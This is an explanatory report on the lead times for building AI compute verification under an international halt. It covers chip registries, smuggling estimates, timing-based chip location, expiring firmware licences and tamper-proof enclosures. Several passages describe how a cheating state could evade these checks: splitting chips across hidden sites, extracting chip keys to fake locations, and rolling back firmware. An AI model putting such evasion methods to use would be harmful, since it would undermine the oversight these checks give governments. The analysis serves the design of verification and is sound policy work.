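# How long it would take to build AI compute verification, and whether a halt can start without it

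## What a halt must verify, and what a lead time measures

AI compute verification means checking how other parties use the specialized computers that AI runs on. "Compute" refers both to those computers and to the amount of calculation they perform. Verification would matter most under a halt, an agreed stop to the development of more capable AI, whether or not existing models may keep running. A government that stops its own companies will want evidence that its rivals have done the same.

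In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to slow the training of new models. Washington and Beijing have so far refused, as Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* recounts.

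If states changed course, few of the tools would be ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed ways states could check on each other in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and judged that the vast majority needed years of research and development before they could be used. The number of years depends on the tool, what the halt forbids, and when one starts counting.

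### Why the checks aim at hardware

An AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, computers process huge quantities of data and adjust the weights a little at each step. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question. Both happen mainly on AI chips, which are processors such as Nvidia's H100 designed for this kind of arithmetic. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between machines. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

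Anyone with access to a model, an algorithm or a dataset can copy it onto a disk and carry it over a border, but chips have to be made in a factory. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) builds its verification schemes around compute because it is a physical asset, which makes it easier to attach controls to than the other ingredients of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that the most advanced models need so much hardware that it is hard to hide, that officials can count this hardware, and that a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. It also explains that inspectors cannot rely on examining the model itself, because current techniques for understanding the inner workings of an AI system are too weak to prove much about them to an outsider.

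Governments worry about what AI can do, and chip counts measure that only indirectly. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of a training run as a rough proxy for danger, but they note that the relationship changes over time, citing an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. A halt that bans training above a fixed number of chips or FLOP would therefore allow more capable models each year unless its members kept lowering the number.

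### Who might cheat

Most of this literature is about detecting cheating by states, which is harder than detecting it by companies. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. They assume that a cheating state has physical access to its own chips and is willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project, and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. They want verification and enforcement to make a forbidden training run, for example, more than 100 times slower, but they think weaker measures could be useful when combined.

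A state of this kind would also avoid building one conspicuous site. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers of 5,000 chips each. Methods for training one model across distant sites are improving, and a 30% cost increase would not deter a government. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to reveal it.

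The researchers proposing a "hardwired pause" are more hopeful. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by members of the group, estimates that going significantly beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. The two positions are compatible because 300,000 chips would fill 60 sites of 5,000, and a government would find 60 sites much harder to hide than one.

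The lead time depends on who might try to defeat the verification. Some recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which shields a calculation from outsiders, including the people who operate the machine. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers it probably good enough to start verifying commercial AI work now, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. A regulator could therefore start checking its own country's companies with these chips, while two rival powers would first have to replace them.

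### Three rules that share a name

In public debate, people use "halt", "pause" and "slowdown" loosely for at least three different rules. A full shutdown turns off every large AI data center. A training stop lets companies keep running the models they already have but bars them from making more capable ones. A pace limit lets development continue at a controlled speed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. One is confirming that a party's declared uses of compute are what it claims and comply with the rules. The other is confirming that there are no undeclared uses, whether inside known data centers or in hidden ones.

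| Rule | What the verifier must know about declared sites | What the verifier must know about undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Whether the machines are running | That nobody operates a large cluster elsewhere |
| Training stop | What the running chips compute, or that they cannot train | That nobody has hidden enough training-capable chips to build a better model |
| Pace limit | How much training and research each developer does, and how capable its newest models are | That no covert project can overtake the declared ones |

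A full shutdown requires the least knowledge to verify. An inspector's visit, a power reading or a thermal satellite image can show whether a declared site is running, so verifiers don't need to know what its chips were computing. The hard part is finding undeclared sites.

A training stop is hard to verify even inside the declared sites, because most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report notes. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the nonprofit where the two worked; it warns that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.) An operator could falsely claim that its chips are only answering customers' questions, and a power meter alone could not show whether the claim is true. The verifier must either learn something about the computation or make sure that the chips are useless for training.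 The hardwired pause takes the second approach. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making training-capable chips and instead make inference-only chips, which can run AI models but are impractical for training them. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher proposes a treaty that bans large-scale training and restricts some research, and he concedes that telling benign AI activity from dangerous activity is difficult.

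The most detailed model of a pace limit is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the proposal as slowing everything down, since its writers do not think people can stave off superintelligence for good. To verify a pace limit, a verifier needs to know how fast each developer is moving, which no meter measures. The obvious way to find out would be to test the models, but MIRI's view in 2026 is that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. *The Scramble*, an essay on how to prepare for such a limit, leaves open what exactly companies would agree to, how anyone would verify it, and whether the limit should cover research and the stockpiling of chips.

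A pace limit can tolerate more hidden hardware than a training stop can. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining chips need not defeat the plan, because a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which draws on the same scenario. Under a training stop, the open projects stand still, so a hidden project that keeps going may eventually pass them.

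The time needed to build verification for a halt depends on the kind of halt, even for the same engineers with the same budget. A government that wanted a full shutdown could do without most of the research that a training stop or a pace limit requires.

### The stages of a lead time

The lead time of a verification tool runs from the decision to build it until it covers enough chips or sites for the parties to rely on it. A working prototype on one rack of servers does not end the lead time, because it verifies nothing about the rest of the world's hardware.

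The interval has five stages. In research, engineers design the tool and show that it works. Next, in adversarial testing, hired attackers (a "red team") try to defeat the tool, and each side searches it for backdoors, secret ways in that the other side may have planted. Mass production then makes enough units for all the chips or sites to be covered. Scher and Thiergart estimated the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions in late 2024, and it has grown since. During installation, technicians fit the devices to the chips, or data centers swap old chips for new ones. The remaining stage is the legal and diplomatic set-up, which requires an agreement on what to check, national laws that let inspectors in, and an organization to employ them.

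Much of this work can happen at once. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a call for recruits, asks for hardware specialists and hackers to build and break devices, and at the same time for diplomats, funders, and entrepreneurs to prepare supply chains. Diplomats can draft an inspection protocol before the device exists. Red teams can attack the first prototype and its designers can then revise it, so research and testing overlap almost entirely.

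Other steps must happen in order. A manufacturer that starts mass production before testing ends risks building the same flaw into a million units. Installers need finished devices, the locations of the chips, and permission to enter the sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that finding chips already sold would depend on owners' reports, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Entering sites in a foreign country requires an agreement first, but a government can always begin on its own territory.

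For a secure processor fixed beside an existing chip to report its location, they allow one to two years for development and then about a year for mass production and fitting. The total of two to three years includes no time for diplomacy. If the tool has to be inside the AI chip itself, the last stage takes longer, because new chips take over a year to become a large share of the world's computing power. Any tool that requires a new building also faces delays unrelated to verification. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes this point about AI development, where new large data centers and extra chip-factory capacity take several years.

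Most tools are still in the early stages. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. In its 2026 recommendations to the US government, the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) still proposes setting up hardware testbeds, prize competitions, federal research programs and a first fully verifiable data center.

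### When the clock starts

Most published figures count from the start of serious effort, so they are easy to misread as forecasts of a date. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Elsewhere in the same report they write of "a few years". In April 2026 Harack again wrote that a robust system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The phrase is loose, but the estimate had not visibly shortened in nine months, as one would expect if only time spent on the work counts toward it.

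If leaders decide on a halt two years from now and nobody starts work on the two-to-three-year device before then, it will be ready four to five years from today, or two to three years after the decision. If engineers start today, they will finish development by the time of the decision, leaving about a year of production and fitting. The lead time is shorter still when counted from a treaty's entry into force, because engineers can work during the negotiations. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement, according to *The Scramble*. If a program began at the start of talks that long, it would finish development well before they ended, and a manufacturer could stockpile devices in the meantime. Only the fitting would have to wait for access.

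Whether anyone will have those years is disputed. *The Scramble* expects the moment of decision to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days and left the key choices to about fifteen people. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, makes a similar forecast in Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He rules out a treaty because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and instead expects a direct deal between the American and Chinese leaders after a deadly AI accident. He says the technology to verify such a deal with confidence does not exist today. If he is right, the lead time that matters is how much remains on the day of the accident.

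### How Scher and Thiergart made their estimates

This two-author report appears to give the fullest published set of estimates. It came out in November 2024 and was posted as a preprint in 2025. It draws on earlier work and conversations with experts, and breaks verification into small building blocks, with 37 table rows for locating chips alone. Most blocks have a rating and a range of years.

The years cover the time to "design and implement" a measure. They assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. This assumption removes most political and organizational delay, so most of the estimates are mainly time for technical research. A "high" rating means that there is no known major technological hurdle. "Medium" means that some innovation is necessary but that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. "Low" means that a mechanism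 is politically intractable or a very difficult technical project. A mechanism rated "high" can still take years. Chips that show signs of tampering and a registry of chip owners are both rated "high", but the estimate is one to five years for the chips and under one year for the registry.

Many mechanisms would take thousands of people to put in place, but Scher and Thiergart treat that effort as easy once the will and the technology exist. They call these "very optimistic assumptions", describe their figures as quick and preliminary, and say they have low confidence in most of them. If the estimates are wrong, the real wait would therefore probably be longer, especially for installation and the legal stage, which they hardly count. However, some of the research they thought necessary has started since 2024, which could shorten the wait.

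The field is small, so similar estimates from different groups may not be independent. Scher is also a co-author of the report by Harack and colleagues, and he, Harack and Baker all took part in the expert discussion behind the UN board's brief. The brief records a much wider spread of opinion on hardware that could verify AI between rival states. The most optimistic experts said it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Scher and Thiergart's ranges are more useful for telling quick tools from slow ones than for setting a date, and the low end of each is best read as what a government might achieve if nearly everything went well.

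## Chip registries and the search for chips already sold

In a chip registry, an authority would record who owns each AI chip and where it is, much as governments register cars. Owners would have to report whenever they sold, moved or scrapped a chip. A data-center registry would list sites, with the operator, address, power supply, and number and type of chips at each. A supply-chain registry would track chips from the factory, through the companies that build them into servers, to the first buyer.

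These records are most useful when compared. If the supply-chain registry lists 10,000 chips going to a company and the company declares only 8,000 in its data centers, somebody has to explain where the other 2,000 went.

### Where the entries come from

The fastest way to fill a registry is to order owners to report what they have. Large companies know how many chips they bought, since a single chip can cost as much as a car. But an owner who wants to hide chips will leave them out of the report, so an authority also needs records that the owner didn't write.

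Manufacturers' sales records are an obvious source for a chip registry, but they name the buyer and may not show where the chips are. Notebookcheck reported that Malaysia's imports of AI processors in one quarter of 2025 were worth about 13% of Nvidia's sales, but Nvidia's accounts sort revenue by the customer's billing address, so they don't show where the goods physically go. A government could demand the delivery addresses, but manufacturers usually don't know what happens to chips after the first sale.

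Serial numbers let an authority track a particular chip across records. But a smuggler can copy a printed number onto another machine, so a stronger scheme would have each chip prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

Comparing a physical count of chips with import records can reveal that some are missing. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors after its founding in 2023, according to press reporting quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Neither the import records nor the count alone would have revealed the gap of about 50,000 chips.

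New chips are best counted at the factory. An authority with monitors at TSMC's factories in Taiwan could register almost every leading chip before anyone could divert it. The main exception is Huawei's Ascend chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A complete record of new chips would therefore need China's cooperation as well as Taiwan's.

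Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They would first establish where every chip is at one moment, through owners' reports, inspections or monitoring at factories, and then monitor the chips so that none leaves unnoticed.

### Under a year on paper

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry of chip owners would take under one year to set up, and the same estimate applies to a registry of data centers. This is plausible because the authority needs a legal order, a reporting form, a database and some staff, none of which has to be invented.

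Their estimate covers building the registry, but a halt would depend on how complete the registry is. At first, it would contain only what honest owners chose to report. Before a rival government could rely on it, someone would have to check the entries and find the owners who didn't reply.

Outside researchers have tracked a substantial share of the world's AI compute using public information, without legal powers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. By September 2026, a map of 86 sites covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A government that could demand answers would presumably account for the big sites quickly. After that, each additional percentage point would take more work, because the remaining chips are at smaller sites with more owners.

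The authority also has to know the total to work out what share it has found, and outside estimates are too coarse for that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the capacity of Google's own chips at between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Google and its suppliers know the true number, so the authority would need their production records. It would also need evidence of which chips no longer exist. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, and if the authority built its registry from sales in the same way, it would keep searching for chips that owners had thrown out years before.

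Computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, whose figures run to November 2026. If production continued at that pace, an authority that recorded every new chip at the factory would have records of about 62% of the world's capacity after one year and 85% after two. The number of older, unrecorded chips would stay the same, and if the halt also stopped chip production, the recorded share would stop rising.

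### What owners must report today

At the end of 2026, none of the three jurisdictions that matter most appears to require companies to register their AI chips.

The United States came closest to a chip registry in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order told companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a rated speed of 10^20 operations per second at one site, or about 50,000 H100s counted at their 8-bit speed, so the rule would have left out most data centers even if it had worked. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The US government now tracks chips mainly when they go abroad, through export licences. According to Epoch AI, a January 2026 rule caps sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more advanced relative of the H100, at 50% of cumulative US sales. Officials can apply that cap using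 Nvidia's sales totals, without knowing where any of the chips sold in the US are.

The EU has something closer to a data-center registry, which it built to track energy use. Data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their owner, location and electricity consumption to a European database. That threshold covers fairly small sites, since 500 kilowatts would run only about 400 H100s by Scher and Thiergart's power figures. Operators don't have to report how many AI chips they own. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP, but the notification covers the model and not the hardware.

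In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must file their algorithms and services with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. These filings also concern models. Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the US has banned for export, as Epoch AI notes. Dealers in China have therefore not had to break domestic export-control rules or avoid a register to sell them.

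The EU would therefore start with a list of buildings, and the US with licence files and whatever it could get from Nvidia, Google and the other American chip designers. These records would be a reasonable start for a one-year project.

### Chips sold before the registry opened

In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's later data on chip owners show that Google held about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. If the stock has since grown 2.6-fold, it is now around 50 million.

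A registry has to list physical chips, while H100-equivalents measure speed. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025. This matches the total in H100-equivalents only by coincidence, because chips differ widely in speed. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, while the TPUv7, one of Google's newest chips in the data, counts as 2.3.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold over 70% of the world's AI compute, so a registry would cover most of it if those five companies reported honestly. Epoch AI's customs-based estimates put 72% of the compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two governments could therefore order reports on roughly four-fifths of that compute on their own.

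For the rest, they would need help from countries such as Malaysia. Its trade minister told reporters in 2025 that Washington wanted to be sure that servers with Nvidia chips reached their intended destination and did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). He had formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules on data centers.

Small owners of AI chips, such as universities, start-ups and rental firms, pose a different problem because there are so many of them. Baker and colleagues leave them out by limiting their verification schemes to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which spares everybody else the intrusion. Scher and Thiergart, however, imagine sites with 5,000 chips, so they think verifiers might have to watch even fairly small data centers.

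Resale makes the records outdated. Developers stop using a leading chip for their largest models after a median of 3.9 years, but the chip is still useful for other work, so its owner has a reason to sell it. Estimates by Epoch AI imply that Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, equal in computing power to roughly 280,000 H100s. Many will have been resold, or will be soon, and the first buyer's name may be the only one on file.

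### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggled chips are the hardest to register because the people holding them have already tried to avoid leaving records. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's compute. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

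Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with the close to 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and press investigations, sellers allegedly diverted or that have gone missing. Epoch AI scales this number up on the assumption that the authorities and reporters have discovered about a quarter of the traffic. It based this fraction partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything between 10% and 80%. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese gray market, which reporters put at between 70 and 100 in 2024, by the volume each one might handle.

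The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 and the market method 700,000. Earlier estimates are similar after allowing for their different dates. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI modeled its market method on the same work. The detection rate is the weak point in these estimates, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

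About nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that lacked room to store or use most of them and passed them on to China through brokers. In the other, journalists have questioned what became of Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips. No court has settled either matter. If the allegations are right, most of the known smuggling went through large corporate orders, and very little through people like the college student who moved six chips. A registry that relied on sales records would have listed the Supermicro customer as the owner of thousands of servers, but an inspector who visited would have found that it had no room for most of them.

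C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and trade data for diverted chips. It thinks its findings almost certainly understate how many chips were diverted, because it counted only those that a document mentioned explicitly.

Under a halt between the United States and China, many of these chips would be easier to reach because Beijing could order its own companies to declare them. But Beijing would also know that the United States couldn't use its sales records to detect any chips left out.

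### The search in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) describe how governments might look for chips the registry misses. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would find existing AI chips, move them to fewer sites, track new ones from the factory and monitor what they all compute.

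Intelligence agencies and domestic police forces would search for the chips together. They would start with mandatory reporting and the supply chain, following each shipment from the manufacturer to its buyer and asking what happened next. To investigate unexplained gaps, they could look for sites that draw far more electricity than their stated business needs, search public sources such as company filings and photographs, and use secret intelligence. Whistleblowers might report chips that no outsider could see. If suspicion remained, the coalition could demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit to an undeclared site.

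Registering chips and searching for those already sold would require almost no new technology, so governments could begin as soon as they agreed, or earlier on their own territory. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs as ready to implement and think a state could run intelligence work without the other side's consent. They are unsure how well either would work, because that depends on how many people know about the hidden chips and how loyal those people are.

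Gathering the chips together should make monitoring easier, because once a chip is in a declared site with cameras at the doors, an inspector only has to confirm that it is still there. But small owners would have to give up machines they use or move them to someone else's building.

How thorough the search has to be depends on what the agreement forbids. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. They argue that verification is practical because advanced AI development takes thousands of expensive chips, but a developer could break their limit with far fewer. An H100 that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would complete about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year, so 80 of them could exceed the limit in twelve months. A hidden site with 5,000 could do it in six days.

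A single violation of that size would not be a disaster. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. The draft sets the limit low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and better algorithms keep reducing that amount. Governments probably could not enforce such a limit on every small cluster in the world through registries alone, but they would have a better chance of preventing a training run that matched the largest runs.

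### What 300,000 missing chips could do

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and governments register 98.5% of them, the share the AI Futures Project thinks the United States and China could track down. That would leave 300,000 H100-equivalents unregistered.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an H100's rated speed as 1.98 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations per second. The chip does about half as many at 16-bit precision, which is common in training. It also spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second is a reasonable assumption. Together the missing chips would perform 1.2 × 10^20 per second. The largest training run in public data is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The missing chips could do that much computation in 4.2 million seconds, or 48 days.

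The result moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Illustrative case | Missing H100-equivalents that work together | Days to complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of 20 million, 1.5% missing | 300,000 | 48 |
| The same, but only a third of the missing chips can work together | 100,000 | 145 |
| Stock of 20 million, 3% missing | 600,000 | 24 |
| Stock of 52 million, 1.5% missing | 780,000 | 19 |

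All of these cases assume that one party controls the missing chips. But some of the missing 1.5% would be broken chips or clerical errors, and the rest would belong to many people in many countries. A cheat would have to buy or seize them, and large purchases of second-hand chips from dozens of dealers would probably attract attention.

Housing all the missing chips at one site would also require a data center as large as the world's largest in June 2025, which held about 300,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. Scaling down from a newer site that has 700,000 H100-equivalents and draws 1.1 gigawatts, it would need about 470 megawatts, as much as some 430,000 American homes. Utilities and construction firms could notice a site that size, and it could be visible in satellite images.

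Splitting the chips among 60 smaller sites would hide the power demand better, but the sites would need fast connections and software that tolerates delays between them, because chips in a training run exchange results constantly. The missing chips would also be a mixture of models, so the faster ones would often stand idle while the slower ones finished. Each site would need technicians, any of whom might reveal the operation. A company could hardly keep all this secret, but a government with its own power stations, telecom networks and secrecy laws might. The number of chips already smuggled into China is more than twice what the 48-day run would need.

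## On-chip and add-on governance hardware

A registry entry gives a chip's location on the day its owner last reported it. If the owner then moves the chip, or starts training a forbidden model on it, the entry stays the same until an inspector visits. Governance hardware would give an authority more recent information, and some designs would also let the authority limit the chip or switch it off. Engineers can build these functions into the AI chip or into a separate device attached beside it.

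A cheating government could have its best engineers attack any of this equipment in its own laboratory for months. Much of the estimated lead time goes into making a device that can withstand that.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

An authority can check where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. The authority sets up "landmark" servers, ordinary computers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the landmark checks the signature and records the delay. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the landmark, because no signal travels faster than light.

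Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a landmark's signal within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometers of the landmark. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If smugglers had taken it to southern China, about 1,900 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, its reply could not reach a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in under 12 milliseconds. The owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not closer.

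Real measurements are looser than this, since signals travel more slowly in cables than in empty space and every router on the way adds a delay. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, an essay in favor of the US bill of that name, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles when a chip contacts a dozen or more landmarks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

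A location check accurate to within 20 miles is enough to tell countries apart, which is what export officials need. Under a halt, the verifier would need to know which building the chip is in. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,200 square miles, enough room for both a declared data center and a secret one. The check also cannot show who is using the chip over the internet, or for what.

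Other ways of locating chips look worse than timing. False signals can easily fool a GPS receiver, and a chip would need an antenna to receive signals from GPS or cell towers. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judged timing the most promising method.

The result is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. Anyone who extracted the key could copy it to an ordinary computer near the declared site, which would answer the landmarks on time while the real chip worked elsewhere. H100s already have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart suspected that a capable state could extract it, because the chips did not appear to have gone through extremely rigorous testing. The chip may also need an internet connection, which operators of sensitive sites often avoid. If a chip stops replying, someone has to visit the site to find out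 whether it has been unplugged, broken or smuggled away.

Scher and Thiergart estimated that timing-based location checks would take two to four years to develop, and rated their feasibility "high". Some engineers think the work would be much quicker. James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would only have to update the chips' firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, because the parts needed for communication are already there. He did not think this would be much work.

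The estimates differ mainly because they assume different opponents. A firmware update could catch a broker who resells servers, since few brokers have a laboratory that can extract keys. If governments can extract keys from existing chips, Scher and Thiergart expect chips with better security to take at least two more years, including testing.

### Licences that run out

An operating licence would let a chip run only for a limited time or a limited amount of computation. The regulator writes a short file that names the chip and the limit, and signs it with a secret key. The chip's firmware checks the signature before the chip does any work. When the licence runs out, the chip stops working until its operator installs a new one. The regulator can make renewal depend on a condition, such as a report of the chip's location. The chip does not need an internet connection, because somebody can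 bring the file on a disk.

The length of the licence determines how much computation a cheating government could do before its chips stopped. Suppose a government holds 300,000 H100-equivalents and breaks the agreement the day after renewal. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, the chips would complete about 3 × 10^26 FLOP under a 30-day licence, or about 60% of the computation that went into Grok 4. Under a seven-day licence, they would complete about 15% of it.

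Licences that limit each chip's computation also leave a gap, because they don't show what the chips do together. An H100 does about 10^21 FLOP in a month of steady work, so a regulator could license each chip for that much and know the world's monthly total. But 1,000 chips could still pool their allowances to reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling on training in MIRI's draft agreement.

The regulator has to keep its signing key secret, because anyone who stole it could issue licences. The chip needs a clock or counter that its owner cannot reset. It also needs protection against "roll-back", in which the owner reinstalls older firmware that doesn't require a licence. H100s appear to have this protection, though Scher and Thiergart doubted that it was strong enough.

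They estimated that firmware licences on current chips would take one to three years, with a "medium" rating, and thought the licences very unlikely to hold up against a state on their own. Cameras or seals that show when someone opens a server might make up for some of this weakness, but using them requires access to the site.

Chipmakers and governments also have reason to dislike the idea. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." An expiring licence comes close to a kill switch, since whoever signs the renewals can shut down a data center by refusing to sign. Neither the US nor China would give the other that power over the data centers its hospitals or army use. The two governments could sign licences jointly, or each keep a reserve of licences for emergencies, but a government with a reserve could also use it to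 cheat for longer.

### Secure processors and enclosures

Both methods would be more reliable if the keys and checks were somewhere the owner could not reach. Engineers could add a small secure processor beside the AI chip and seal both in an enclosure. The processor would hold the keys, answer the landmarks and check the licences.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody has opened it, for example through a broken seal. This is useful only if an inspector checks it, and the owner can use the chip in the meantime. A tamper-proof enclosure disables the chip when someone breaks in, either by erasing the chip's keys or by destroying the hardware. Banks already protect their encryption keys with similar devices, some of which contain a mesh of fine wires that triggers the erasure when a drill cuts it.

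An AI server is harder to enclose securely than the hardware that stores a bank's cryptographic keys. It uses hundreds of times more power, so its enclosure needs openings for cooling and cables, which an attacker might use. Technicians would also need a way in to replace failed parts, one that a cheater could not copy. False alarms would be expensive because each one could destroy a chip.

Scher and Thiergart estimated one to five years for tamper-proof chips, the same as for tamper-evident ones, but gave them a lower rating, "medium". They cited the startup TamperSec as an example of existing work. Some versions would require replacing the AI chips, while technicians could add others to chips already in use.

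The secure processor is another possible weak point, because each side will suspect that the other has altered it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could examine the designs and then test a few randomly selected chips from the factory. If 1% of the chips were altered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The experts would still have to recognize the alteration, which could be very hard with a chip.

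A simple governance processor can be far slower than an AI chip, so manufacturers can produce it in larger numbers and experts have less to check. OpenTitan, a security chip with a public design, shows that outsiders can inspect such hardware, although Scher and Thiergart found little precedent for processors that rival states both trust.

### FlexHEG and its several time estimates

In 2024 Petrie and colleagues proposed combining these parts in one device, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. Besides the secure processor and the enclosure, it has a part that disables the chip after tampering, encrypted links between devices, and a way to update the rules. It also has an "interlock", which lets the processor stop the AI chip instead of only monitoring it and reporting.

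The device could enforce many rules. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory for a verifier to compare with the work the operator declared. It could also encrypt the traffic between chips so only approved partners can read it, which would prevent an operator from linking thousands of chips into a training cluster. Governments could install the device first and agree on the rules afterwards. If the device worked well enough, they might not need to know where a chip was, because the chip would follow the same rules anywhere.

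Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take two to five years to develop a way to restrict chips to a list of approved programs. They estimated two to fifteen years, with a "low" rating, for blocking particular training operations such as backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight. They thought blocking backpropagation might prove impossible because it is mathematically similar to the other work a chip does.

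The same report contains several figures for this family of devices, and they are easy to confuse:

| What the figure covers | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|
| Designing and testing one version that technicians could later add to existing chips | Under 2 years |
| A version that only reports location | 1–2 years to develop, then about 1 year to produce and fit |
| A secure processor and enclosure for existing chips or servers | 1–3 years |
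| The main flexible design, able to enforce many rules | 2–5 years |
| New AI chips with stronger security, including the time until they make up most of the stock | 2–5 years |

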